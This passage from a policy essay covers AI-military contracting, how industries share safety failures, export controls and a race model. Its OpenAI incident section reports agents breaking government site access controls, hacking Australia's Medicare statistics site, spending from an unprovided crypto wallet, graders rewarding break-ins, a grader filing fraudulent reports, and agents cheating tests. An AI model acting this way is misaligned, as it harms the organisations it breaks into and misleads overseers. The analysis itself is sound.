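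If the state makes these decisions, it also needs officials who check whether a use is safe. Bot Mutiny cites a GAO finding that the Pentagon's council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By February 2026, the Pentagon had filled only three of its ten authorized positions for this work.

### What other companies accepted

Hours after the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to provide its models for the Pentagon's classified network, and it published part of the contract the next day. The Pentagon may use the models for "all lawful purposes," but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. In March, OpenAI said the two sides had added language against intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

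OpenAI's limit on weapons is looser than Anthropic's because it depends on what the government's rules require. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood when it signed, so a later change would not weaken the protection. It also says it will run the models only in the cloud, control its own safety software and involve security-cleared employees.

In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater." He was criticizing a rival that had just won work from his customer, so this is not neutral evidence. Technical safeguards could restrain the military more than Anthropic's contract did, since Anthropic had no way to enforce its terms. But they could also create legal trouble for OpenAI. If good intentions don't matter under the 2018 law, the Pentagon might be able to call a supplier's safety software a supply chain risk too.

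xAI had agreed to the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work before Anthropic's deadline. Google followed with a classified agreement in April, according to the technology publication The Information. The reported wording permits any lawful government purpose and says that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. Google and the Pentagon thus share a stated expectation about these uses, but the Pentagon decides what counts as appropriate oversight.

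### What happens when a supplier is hard to replace?

Anthropic could refuse without leaving the military short of AI because there were several suppliers. But those other suppliers also limited what the refusal could achieve, since the Pentagon could use another company's model. Anthropic's limits would restrain the Pentagon only if the other suppliers insisted on the same limits or Congress wrote them into law. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, but this did not stop their employers from making deals.

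The Air Force also relied on having another supplier when it suspended Boeing in 2003 for obtaining a competitor's documents. Anthropic, by contrast, had insisted on a precaution. A government that can easily replace its suppliers has more power to punish both careless and cautious companies.

Even Anthropic was not fully replaceable. The Pentagon gave itself months to remove Claude. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, while government lawyers were defending the designation. This looks a little like the exception the Air Force made for Boeing's spy satellite launch, and officials seem to find ways around a ban when the banned company has something they badly want.

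Anthropic could afford to refuse because most of its revenue came from private customers. But many of those customers also work for the military, so the government could threaten more revenue than it paid Anthropic directly. The company estimated that the full set of restrictions would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by lawyers for Law360, suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a risk.

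If only one frontier developer remained in the American bloc, the Pentagon could not easily threaten to exclude it, so the developer might be able to insist on a safety limit, at least for a while. But the government would also have a stronger reason to override it. The Cairo Review expects the state's position to harden once a model becomes strategically indispensable. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act is an early example, and the gradual controls of soft nationalization could have a similar effect. A developer that depended on the Pentagon for most of its revenue, as defense contractors do, might never refuse its demands.

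If the military had two developers to choose from, its ability to use AI in disputed ways would depend heavily on whether both refused to allow them. Each would know that the other could take its contracts by allowing those uses, and a formal agreement to refuse together might expose them to an antitrust suit. A law against the disputed uses would remove this pressure, because neither company could win business by allowing them.

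## Do firms within one bloc tell each other what went wrong?

Companies in the same bloc fairly readily share information about common enemies, such as hackers, but are much slower to tell each other about their own mistakes. The main exception is American nuclear power, where operators began inspecting each other's plants after an accident that a timely warning might have prevented.

### The American nuclear operators' institute

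On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. They avoided an accident because the reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power and they noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, then urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

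That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. INPO's inspection teams, which include employees of other utilities, visit each plant about every two years, usually spend about two weeks watching people work, and rate the plant on a scale from 1, the best, to 5. INPO also collects reports of failures and near misses, decides which ones could happen elsewhere, and sends recommendations to every plant. On the next visit, the inspectors check whether the plant has followed them.

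INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant, so it relies on embarrassment and money. It keeps its plant ratings from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where those with badly run plants have to face colleagues who know about it. The utilities' joint insurer requires companies to belong to INPO and charges less for plants with good ratings. INPO can also appeal to an executive's superiors. In 1987, regulators shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's two top executives soon left.

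Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* that the nuclear industry's self-regulation worked surprisingly well because each operator had a reason to care how the others ran their plants. If any plant had an accident, every operator could lose money and public support. After Three Mile Island, for example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission held up new licenses for the whole industry, including companies that had done nothing wrong.

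A typical American nuclear plant had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and none by the late 2000s. How much of this INPO achieved is hard to tell, because the commission also became much stricter after 1979. INPO regularly inspected Davis-Besse while acid was eating through its reactor lid, but did not prevent the damage. Peach Bottom's executives left only after the commission had closed the plant, so INPO probably owes some of its influence to the commission.

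INPO also depends on secrecy. In 1992, a federal appeals court let the commission withhold INPO's event reports from a public interest group, partly because companies might otherwise stop volunteering information. Secrecy makes it easier for operators to be candid, but it also prevents people who live near a badly rated plant from learning its rating.

Most of the utilities had regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so they didn't lose customers by helping another plant. INPO has survived the opening of many electricity markets to competition, which suggests that rivals can keep sharing. But advice on training an AI model could help a competitor much more than advice on preventing a stuck valve, which does little to help a rival sell electricity.

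### The RBMK reactors

The Soviet nuclear industry had a much worse record of sharing lessons before the Chernobyl accident, even though it was a single state-run industry, which might seem ideal for sharing them. The fullest account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), also known as INSAG-7, by a group of experts who advise the International Atomic Energy Agency. It revised an earlier report that had relied on Soviet officials and mostly blamed the plant's operators.

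The IAEA's experts found that Chernobyl's operators did not know the nature and causes of a 1975 accident at the Leningrad plant, which used the same Soviet reactor design, the RBMK. That accident had shown that a power surge in one part of the core could damage the reactor. The experts said the operators didn't know this because the organizations that ran the plants did not exchange enough information. Leningrad belonged to the secretive ministry that built nuclear weapons, while Chernobyl belonged to the energy ministry.

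The operators did receive a new rule after the Leningrad accident. They had to shut the reactor down if the core held less than the equivalent of 15 control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. According to a Chernobyl operator's account in Nuclear Engineering International, staff at the RBMK plants thought the rule was meant to help them spread power evenly through the core. They did not know that with too few rods, a small rise in power could cause further rises. The reactor's designers had also made the rule hard to follow, because the computer that calculated the number was about 50 meters from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result.

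In 1983, engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered a second fault that could make an emergency shutdown briefly increase the reactor's power. Each control rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully withdrawn rod came down, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the channel. Water also absorbs neutrons, so the reaction there sped up before the absorbing part of the rod could slow it down.

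The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about this fault. He also promised design changes and a limit on how far operators could withdraw the rods, but neither followed. According to the IAEA's experts, it was widely believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur. Almost exactly those conditions occurred at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986. The operators had withdrawn nearly all the rods during a test, and the emergency shutdown probably helped cause the surge that destroyed the reactor, though the experts could not establish exactly what started the surge.

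Secrecy between organizations is a good explanation for what happened to the lesson of 1975, but not to the lesson of 1983. In 1983 the warning reached the other plants, but nobody made sure anyone acted on it. INPO's follow-up inspections address this problem, which more openness alone would not have solved.

### What defense companies share

An engineer cleared for one secret weapons program generally can't discuss it with anyone outside the program, even a colleague at the same company. Details of a failure can also reveal trade secrets, and an official who passes one contractor's secrets to another without authority may be committing a crime. Competitors that discuss designs or suppliers risk an antitrust investigation, and a written admission of a fault can help someone suing the company.

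The defense industry has found ways around some of these obstacles. One is the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program, which agencies and contractors use to warn each other about defective and counterfeit parts. It began in 1959 with missile components. Since 2019, many federal contracts have required companies to check the program's warnings and to report certain serious defects within 60 days. A bad bolt or chip often comes from a supplier that several companies share, so the company that reports it usually isn't admitting its own mistake.

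The Defense Industry Initiative of 1986 was meant to address misconduct, not to spread engineering lessons. After a series of overcharging scandals, 32 contractors promised to adopt codes of ethics, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, disclose violations to the government and meet regularly to compare methods. The companies tell each other how they run their ethics programs but report details of actual violations to the government, which avoids most problems with trade secrets. Nobody inspects members the way the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects nuclear plants, and Boeing still obtained Lockheed Martin's confidential documents while it belonged to the initiative.

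The information that firms exchange about cyber threats is more practical. In the late 2000s, the Pentagon began a program in which contractors report attacks on their networks to a military center. The center removes the victim's name and sends the other contractors a description of the attack, including details such as the internet addresses and malicious files that the hackers used. In 2012, the Pentagon opened the program to all contractors with security clearances. Two years later, the antitrust agencies announced that properly designed sharing of this kind was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

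The success of the cyber program is weak evidence that companies would share their own design errors. A hacker's internet address reveals almost nothing about the victim's products, and every contractor wants to stop the same attackers. An engineer's report on why a missile failed would reveal much more about the product, and competitors don't have the same shared interest in fixing the problem.

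### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, gives AI companies an exchange much like the Pentagon's program. Its director told Congress that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Frontier Model Forum testimony, 2026). xAI does not belong, and neither does any Chinese or European developer.

*FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025 to share three kinds of information. The first is weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's safeguards. The second is threats from people who try to break into models or manipulate them. The third is dangerous capabilities of models, including helping with biological weapons, hacking, and acting on their own. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged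 security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks, and improved safety procedures. The sharing is voluntary, and outsiders can't easily check how complete or prompt it is.

Two of these categories would be familiar to a defense contractor, because they mostly concern outsiders who attack or misuse a product. The blog post *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, which credits Bloomberg, reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also began using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that copy their models. A rival bloc can thus give competitors a reason to cooperate, though here they were protecting their businesses at least as much as safety.

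The agreement covers AI systems that misbehave without any attacker less clearly. A member might report such behavior as a weakness or a dangerous capability, but the agreement does not clearly tell members to describe their own accidents to each other. The Frontier Model Forum treats incident reporting to regulators as a separate activity, in which information normally goes only from a company to an authority.

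Members may also worry about how others will use the information they share. Amazon reportedly pointed out a flaw in Fable 5 to officials. There is no public evidence that it learned of the flaw through the Forum, but a company might now hesitate to describe a jailbreak to a competitor that could report it to the government. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum asked for clearer frameworks and legal protections for companies that share information. Protection from lawsuits would ease some of this reluctance, but not the fear of a government order.

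### OpenAI's incident reports

OpenAI has gone further than the Forum's agreement by publishing cases in which its own agents misbehaved. It began doing so after the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In September, the company wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. It soon published six cases and introduced an internal process for reporting safety problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

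By mid-October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most had happened in May or June, and that OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months later. In one, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The agent repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent money from it to finish a task.

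Other companies that train agents with automated graders could check for the fault described in these reports. OpenAI uses AI models to grade its agents' work, and in the hospital case the grader did not consistently treat the break-in as a problem. If a grader rewards a successful break-in, training makes the next one more likely. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suspects that this helped cause the Hugging Face hack. In a case from October 6, the grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading, monitored all training and testing of this kind, and cut models off from the live internet during that work.

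The reports resemble INPO's accounts of failures and near misses in some ways, but OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and nobody checks whether its competitors respond. The number 19 is also weak evidence about whether OpenAI's agents behave worse than other companies' agents, because a company that looked less carefully or published less would seem safer.

### The Medicare breach

The best-documented case is the breach of a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get private data from one Australian agency, then hacked into the statistics site, which belongs to another agency, Services Australia. It read internal files and took public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

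The table below follows the documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), with dates in Australian time.

| Date | Event | Days since breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the Medicare site | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
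| September 15 | They confirm the security flaw | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and national security officials learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, which it discovered while reviewing billions of training and testing runs. Better monitoring could shorten that delay. The company then waited at least 29 days to tell the victim, which is harder to excuse. An American defense contractor has 72 hours to report a cyberattack that affects sensitive military data, although in that case the contractor is the victim.

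The email was also a poor warning. OpenAI sent it under the heading of a "security vulnerability" to an inbox where the public reports security flaws. It explained that an OpenAI model had used the flaw, but a break-in by a major AI company's agent called for a direct message to senior officials. Australia is a close American ally with its own AI safety institute, so distrust between blocs does not explain the delay.

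OpenAI apologized on September 28 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It named four agencies whose websites its models had accessed and set up a local taskforce, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) that the company admitted to Australian lawmakers on October 6 that it had mishandled the breach.

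California's reporting law probably would not have helped, because it mainly covers deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists the choices in designing such a law, including which incidents count, whether near misses do, who receives reports, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens afterward. Australia could have found out in August under a law that counted unauthorized access to outside systems, set a deadline of a few days and named an office to receive reports, though such a law would not have shortened the first 54 days.

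### The METR redactions

Some information about risk could also help a competitor build more powerful AI. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the outside evaluation group METR used internal data and documents that Anthropic provided to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from using AI in the research.

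Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said this information "could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still state its main conclusions and tell readers where they depended on missing evidence. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other researchers can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

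The judgment matters because METR did not fully agree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions in November. On December 4, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report. White called the missing information highly commercially sensitive and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

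Anthropic's explanation is convenient for Anthropic, but it could still be right. In the race model, a bigger lead lets the leader take more precautions, so a report that helped others catch up could make everyone less careful. Nuclear operators never faced this problem when reporting a stuck valve. Only Anthropic and METR have seen the redacted material, so outsiders can't tell how much of it would help a competitor. An official inspector bound by confidentiality could check the evidence without publishing it, which is roughly how the government tests models in classified facilities.

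The same excuse would be much weaker for most of OpenAI's incidents. A competitor that learns a grader rewarded hacking gets a warning but probably little help in building a stronger model.

### Does it help to have only a few companies?

Six companies can arrange to share information about failures more easily than fifty can. They need to agree on fewer things, the same experts meet repeatedly, and each company would suffer a larger share of the damage if the public turned against the industry. But the Soviet case shows that having few organizations isn't enough, and INPO succeeded with dozens of members.

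Anonymous reporting is also difficult with so few members. The Pentagon's center can hide one victim among hundreds of contractors. If the Forum circulated an anonymous report about a coding agent, the other five members could probably guess whose it was.

AI companies are also less clearly hostages of each other than nuclear operators were. When the government restricted Fable 5, other developers could keep selling their models, and when the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, OpenAI gained a contract. A company that expects to win its rival's customers has less reason to prevent the rival's accident. But the Medicare breach strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law in 2027, which would presumably apply to OpenAI's competitors too. The shared interest that Rees described is therefore stronger when accidents lead to rules for every company than when only one company is punished.

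The conditions that make sharing easier also make collusion easier. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers and their trade association over an agreement to share patents on pollution controls. The department alleged that they had used the agreement to avoid competing over these controls and to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers could similarly begin by agreeing to exchange safety research and end by promising each other that nobody would adopt an expensive precaution first.

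O'Keefe notes that cooperation on AI safety may raise antitrust questions. The risk is probably small when companies describe past failures and much larger when they agree on future products. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for companies to "pace the frontier." A private agreement among competitors to slow down could make AI safer, but it would also limit what they offered customers, which would give antitrust officials good reason to question it.

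Companies could reduce the risk by exchanging reports through an outside body and deciding separately how to respond. But under that arrangement a developer could ignore a warning, as the Soviet designers did after 1983. If competitors checked each other's responses, they would also learn about each other's unreleased products. A government inspector could check the responses without giving competitors that information.

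## What do export controls do to the exchange of safety knowledge?

American export controls rarely stop a company from publishing safety research, but they can make it illegal to help a foreign rival work out why a machine failed. The satellite makers Loral and Hughes helped China investigate rocket crashes in the 1990s, and the resulting cases cost $52 million to settle. AI developers currently face much looser rules on sharing knowledge, and commercial secrecy probably keeps more of their safety work from rivals than the law does.

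### How the controls reach knowledge

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through CoCom, a committee they set up in 1949. Its members kept common lists of goods and technology that they would not sell to the Soviet bloc, and any member could veto another's request for an exception. CoCom was not based on a treaty, so enforcement depended on each government. Despite the controls, companies in Japan and Norway sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers in the early 1980s.

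CoCom dissolved in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Its 42 members include Russia but not China. They agree on lists of sensitive technology, but each government decides which exports to approve, and no other member can veto them. Changing the lists requires every member's consent, so Russia can block new controls. The United States and several allies have therefore begun to adopt some matching controls outside the arrangement.

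In the United States, the State Department controls exports of weapons, and the Commerce Department controls exports of most goods with both civilian and military uses. Under both systems, telling a foreigner something can count as an export, even within the country. Published information is generally exempt, and so is fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists normally publish.

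The exemption is weaker for weapons, because the State Department also controls "defense services", such as helping a foreigner design or repair a missile, even when the help uses only public information. For example, an American can give a foreigner an encyclopedia article without a license, but an experienced engineer who uses the same article to guide a technical discussion may need one. Lamb (2005), in *Satellites, Security, and Scandal*, questions the point of applying this policy to investigations that involve nothing secret. One answer is that an expert's most valuable contribution is often knowing which public fact matters, a form of tacit knowledge.

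### The crash of Intelsat 708

On February 15, 1996, a Chinese Long March 3B rocket on its first flight tipped over as it left the launch pad at Xichang. It hit a hillside 22 seconds later and destroyed a nearby village. China reported six deaths, while other accounts estimated about 100. The rocket was carrying Intelsat 708, a communications satellite built by Loral. Long March rockets had already destroyed two Hughes satellites, in 1992 and 1995.

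The Chinese launch company, China Great Wall, soon traced the failure to the inertial platform, which tracks the rocket's orientation. But insurers, who had paid almost $500 million in claims for Chinese launch failures, refused to cover the next launch until outsiders had reviewed the diagnosis. China Great Wall asked a senior Loral engineer, Wah Lim, to lead the review. Lim recruited colleagues from Loral, engineers from Hughes and Daimler-Benz Aerospace, and several retired experts.

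The platform sat inside movable frames, which small motors turned to keep it steady while the rocket moved. The rocket had veered three times, about once every seven seconds. Chinese engineers thought that a wire to the inner frame's motor had broken and then kept reconnecting and disconnecting. The reviewers found this unlikely. Chinese tests had reproduced only the first seven or eight seconds of the flight, and the theory did not explain why the signal from another part, the follow-up frame, had stayed flat when it should have oscillated. The Chinese team had treated that signal as bad data.

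The reviewers suggested that a single break with no reconnection would be a simpler explanation. They added that the break might be somewhere else, such as in the follow-up frame, and recommended tests. Loral faxed a draft of their report to China Great Wall on May 7 and the finished version on May 10. Chinese engineers started testing the follow-up frame about ten days later. Within a month they had found the fault there, in deteriorated connections between gold and aluminum inside an amplifier. The engineers had listed a fault in this frame as a possibility in March but then ruled it out, so the reviewers had mostly revived an earlier idea.

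Loral had no license for any of this, and it had received several warnings. Its licenses for two other Chinese launches explicitly excluded failure analysis. On April 11, members of a security committee at the company agreed that any report should go to the State Department before it went to China, but nobody was assigned to tell Lim. Executives at Loral's parent company later said that other business had distracted them, mainly the sale of Loral's defense businesses to Lockheed Martin. Loral's general counsel and its export control manager tried to stop the report on May 10, the day it went out. The government learned about the review a few days later, when a Pentagon export analyst read about it in a trade newspaper.

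### What did China gain?

A satellite rocket and a long-range missile can be nearly the same machine with different cargo. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a 2003 report on the satellite cases, notes that China used its CSS-4 intercontinental missile as the booster for the Long March 2, 3 and 4 rockets. Better reliability makes a missile force much more effective. If a country has 20 missiles and each works 70 percent of the time, it can expect 14 to work. At 90 percent it can expect 18, and it would need about 26 of the less reliable missiles to match that.

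Not every improvement to a rocket helps with missiles, however. An interagency team that examined the case in 1998 thought China was unlikely to use this guidance system in future intercontinental missiles. It worried more that Chinese engineers had seen how Western engineers diagnose a failure, because China could apply those methods to any missile. A House committee under Representative Christopher Cox was more alarmed. It judged that China could adapt the guidance system for a planned mobile missile, and found that the 44 corrections China announced in 1997 covered all the reviewers' recommendations. Loral denied that its work had led to any of the corrections.

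Government agencies disagreed about the damage. In June 1996, the CIA saw no proliferation concern in the report. The Pentagon found a potential for moderate harm that August, and in 1997 it concluded that the help was likely to make Chinese missiles more reliable. Lamb says that none of the agencies found actual harm to national security, but according to the Congressional Research Service, at least three classified studies reportedly did. The published assessments mostly describe possible or likely effects, so outsiders can't resolve this disagreement.

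By October 2003, China had reported 28 successful launches in a row. If each launch had a 10 percent chance of failing, a run that long would happen only about 5 percent of the time, so Chinese rockets had probably become more reliable. But China had also made many changes of its own, and the launch record can't show how many of the successes were due to American advice.

### A leak or an accident investigation?

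Critics of the companies have a strong case that the review was a real leak. The reviewers pointed to the right part of the rocket, China began testing it within days, and the U.S. government never had a chance to remove anything from the report. Even if China would have found the fault eventually, the review probably saved it time and perhaps another rocket.

But the review was also an investigation of a crash that had killed people. In the same report that questioned the wiring, the reviewers told China to take safety around the launch site more seriously. Applying for a license would probably not have helped much, because the Pentagon said afterward that it would have recommended refusing one. Without a license, engineers who thought the official explanation was wrong would have had no legal way to explain why.

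As a compromise, Loral's export staff had told the reviewers that without a license they could receive Chinese data, ask for clarification, and accept or reject the conclusions. But a question can convey a lot of information. Asking why the signal from the follow-up frame was flat may have been the most useful thing the reviewers did for China. Loral apparently understood this risk, because in early April it had proposed license terms for two other launches under which its staff would neither comment nor ask questions in a failure analysis.

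Lamb concludes the controls that followed did more harm than good, because China could get similar technology elsewhere and the restrictions weakened an industry the American military depends on. This is a reasonable argument against broad controls on satellites, but it is less convincing as a defense of the Loral review, because China could not have learned from another country's satellites which part of its own rocket had failed.

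### Hughes and the munitions list

Hughes had a better claim that officials had approved its work. After the 1995 crash, its engineers concluded that the rocket's fairing, the cover that protects a satellite during ascent, had failed. Chinese investigators blamed the satellite, and the two sides eventually announced that both explanations could be true. A Commerce Department official, who assumed the fairing was part of the satellite, let Hughes send China its analysis, including recommendations for a better fairing. But the fairing was part of the rocket, so only the State Department could approve the release, and Hughes's own specialists knew this.

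The military value of this advice was also doubtful. China's existing missiles did not use fairings, although a future submarine-launched missile might.

Loral settled with the State Department in January 2002 for $20 million, of which $14 million went to the government and $6 million to improving the company's compliance. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in March 2003. Their settlement covered the 1995 crash and Hughes's part in the Intelsat review. The Justice Department never filed criminal charges against any of the companies.

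By then, Congress had already reversed the Clinton administration's 1996 decision to move the licensing of commercial satellites to the Commerce Department. Under the 1998 law, the State Department regulated every communications satellite as a munition from March 1999. Lamb attributes the change partly to politics, since the satellite cases coincided with campaign finance scandals and President Clinton's impeachment.

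The government partly reversed the change in 2014 by moving commercial communications satellites back to the Commerce Department's list, but the State Department kept control over help with launch failures. Slides by Wolf, the Commerce official then in charge of export controls, list "launch failure analysis" among the services that stayed under the stricter rules. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) still has a section on mandatory licenses for crash investigations. The reform therefore helped companies that sell satellites more than engineers who want to explain a failure.

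It is hard to tell how many investigations these rules prevented, because American companies stopped launching satellites from China and so had no more crashes there to investigate. A European manufacturer later built satellites without controlled American parts, and China launched those instead.

### Chips, model weights and remote access

US export controls on AI have mainly covered computing power. Since October 2022, companies have needed a license to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to extend the controls to trained models. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, announced license requirements for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The rule covered models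 trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. It exempted open-weight models and closed models less capable than the best open ones.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this rule, and rescinded most of it in November 2026. The special export category for model weights is also gone, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). But officials can still use export controls against an individual model, as they did with Fable 5.

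U.S. chip policy has loosened in some ways and tightened in others. In January 2026, the government stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200, and began reviewing applications case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that the sales must meet strict conditions, including third-party testing in the United States. In November, the government closed a gap that had let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in other countries' data centers without importing any. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a license to supply such chips to a data center that provides a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

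The threshold is fairly low. Morrison Foerster gives it as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40 percent of those chips' top speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. The rule can therefore affect research projects far smaller than the training of a frontier model.

These chip rules don't stop Chinese researchers from reading American safety papers. But repeating an experiment on a large model, or checking whether a safeguard still works as models improve, takes computing power. The rule's summary mentions an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose social media posts, but none for safety research. A Chinese company could still apply for a license for chips to use in safety research, and officials would consider the application individually. An exception for safety research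 would be hard to enforce, because chips that can test a model can usually help train one.

### What can AI developers share?

The table below describes the main American rules in early December 2026. It leaves out the broader sanctions on countries such as Iran and North Korea.

| Knowledge | Do export rules restrict it? | Main other obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers, public tests and open weights | Generally no | The developer may choose not to publish |
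| Unpublished safety methods for commercial models | Usually no, except for blacklisted companies and some military users | Trade secrets |
| Weights of closed models | No special category, but officials can restrict individual models | Trade secrets and security |
| Unpublished designs for advanced chips | Yes, for China | Trade secrets |
| Help with a foreign military's AI weapon | Yes, even if all the information is public | Classification |

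A developer that wants to warn everyone about a fault can therefore usually publish the warning, as OpenAI did with its reports on its misbehaving agents. Helping another developer privately is riskier. In January 2025, the Commerce Department blacklisted Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer. An American company then needed a license to send Zhipu unpublished technical advice, even for a method it could freely send to most other foreign companies. It could avoid needing a license by publishing the method, but some advice is only useful to a developer with a particular fault, and some would also help attackers.

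China has its own export controls. In 2020 it added certain recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies restricted for export, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. Chinese officials could extend such rules to safety methods if they thought those methods gave China an advantage.

For now, commercial secrecy seems to restrict more safety knowledge than export law does. Developers routinely keep training methods, internal test results and details of their safeguards from companies they could legally share them with. When Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report, it did not cite export controls, and it was also withholding that evidence from American competitors, to whom export controls would mostly not apply.

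This could change if American and Chinese developers wanted to work on a failure together. They would need to exchange logs, ask detailed questions and suggest what to test next, much as the Loral reviewers did. No AI company seems to have faced a public penalty for giving a rival safety advice, so nobody knows how strictly officials would treat such advice, and a cautious lawyer who knew about Loral might tell the engineers to stay silent.

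### Safety methods that also raise capability

Some safety knowledge makes AI more capable, because the fault that makes a system dangerous can also make it less useful. A better diagnosis made the Long March rocket more reliable for the same reason. Suppose a coding agent learns to cheat on its tests because its automated grader rewards any program that passes. Fixing the grader makes the agent more honest and better at writing programs that work. A rival that learned how to find such faults could train stronger agents.

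Training models on human feedback is a well-known example. Researchers developed it partly to make AI follow people's intentions, and it also made language models much more useful. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

Other methods give a rival little or no extra capability. Training a model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons does not make it better at mathematics. Neither does a rule that engineers must test agents without access to the live internet, or a procedure for telling the victim of a break-in. The Loral report's advice about safety around the launch site could likewise have protected villagers without making a missile more likely to reach its target.

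A simple test is whether a developer that cared nothing about safety would still want the information. Such a developer would want a better way to find training faults, but not a stricter refusal policy. Some cases are harder to classify. Tests for dangerous abilities can reveal how to get the best performance out of a model. Monitoring usually slows an agent down, but it might make a military willing to use an agent it would otherwise consider too unreliable.

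The race model shows why a leader might hesitate to share a method that makes safety cheaper. Suppose that each unit of safety costs the leader *a* units of speed and its rival *b* units. By the same reasoning as before, the rival has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

s ≤ Δ/(a − b(1 − e)).

If *a* and *b* are both 1, this is the original limit, Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety of 0.25. If a new method halves the cost for the leader alone, the leader can choose 0.67. If the leader shares the method, it can choose only 0.5, because the rival can now win without taking as much risk. In this model, sharing the method lets the leader choose much more safety than having no method, but less than keeping it secret.

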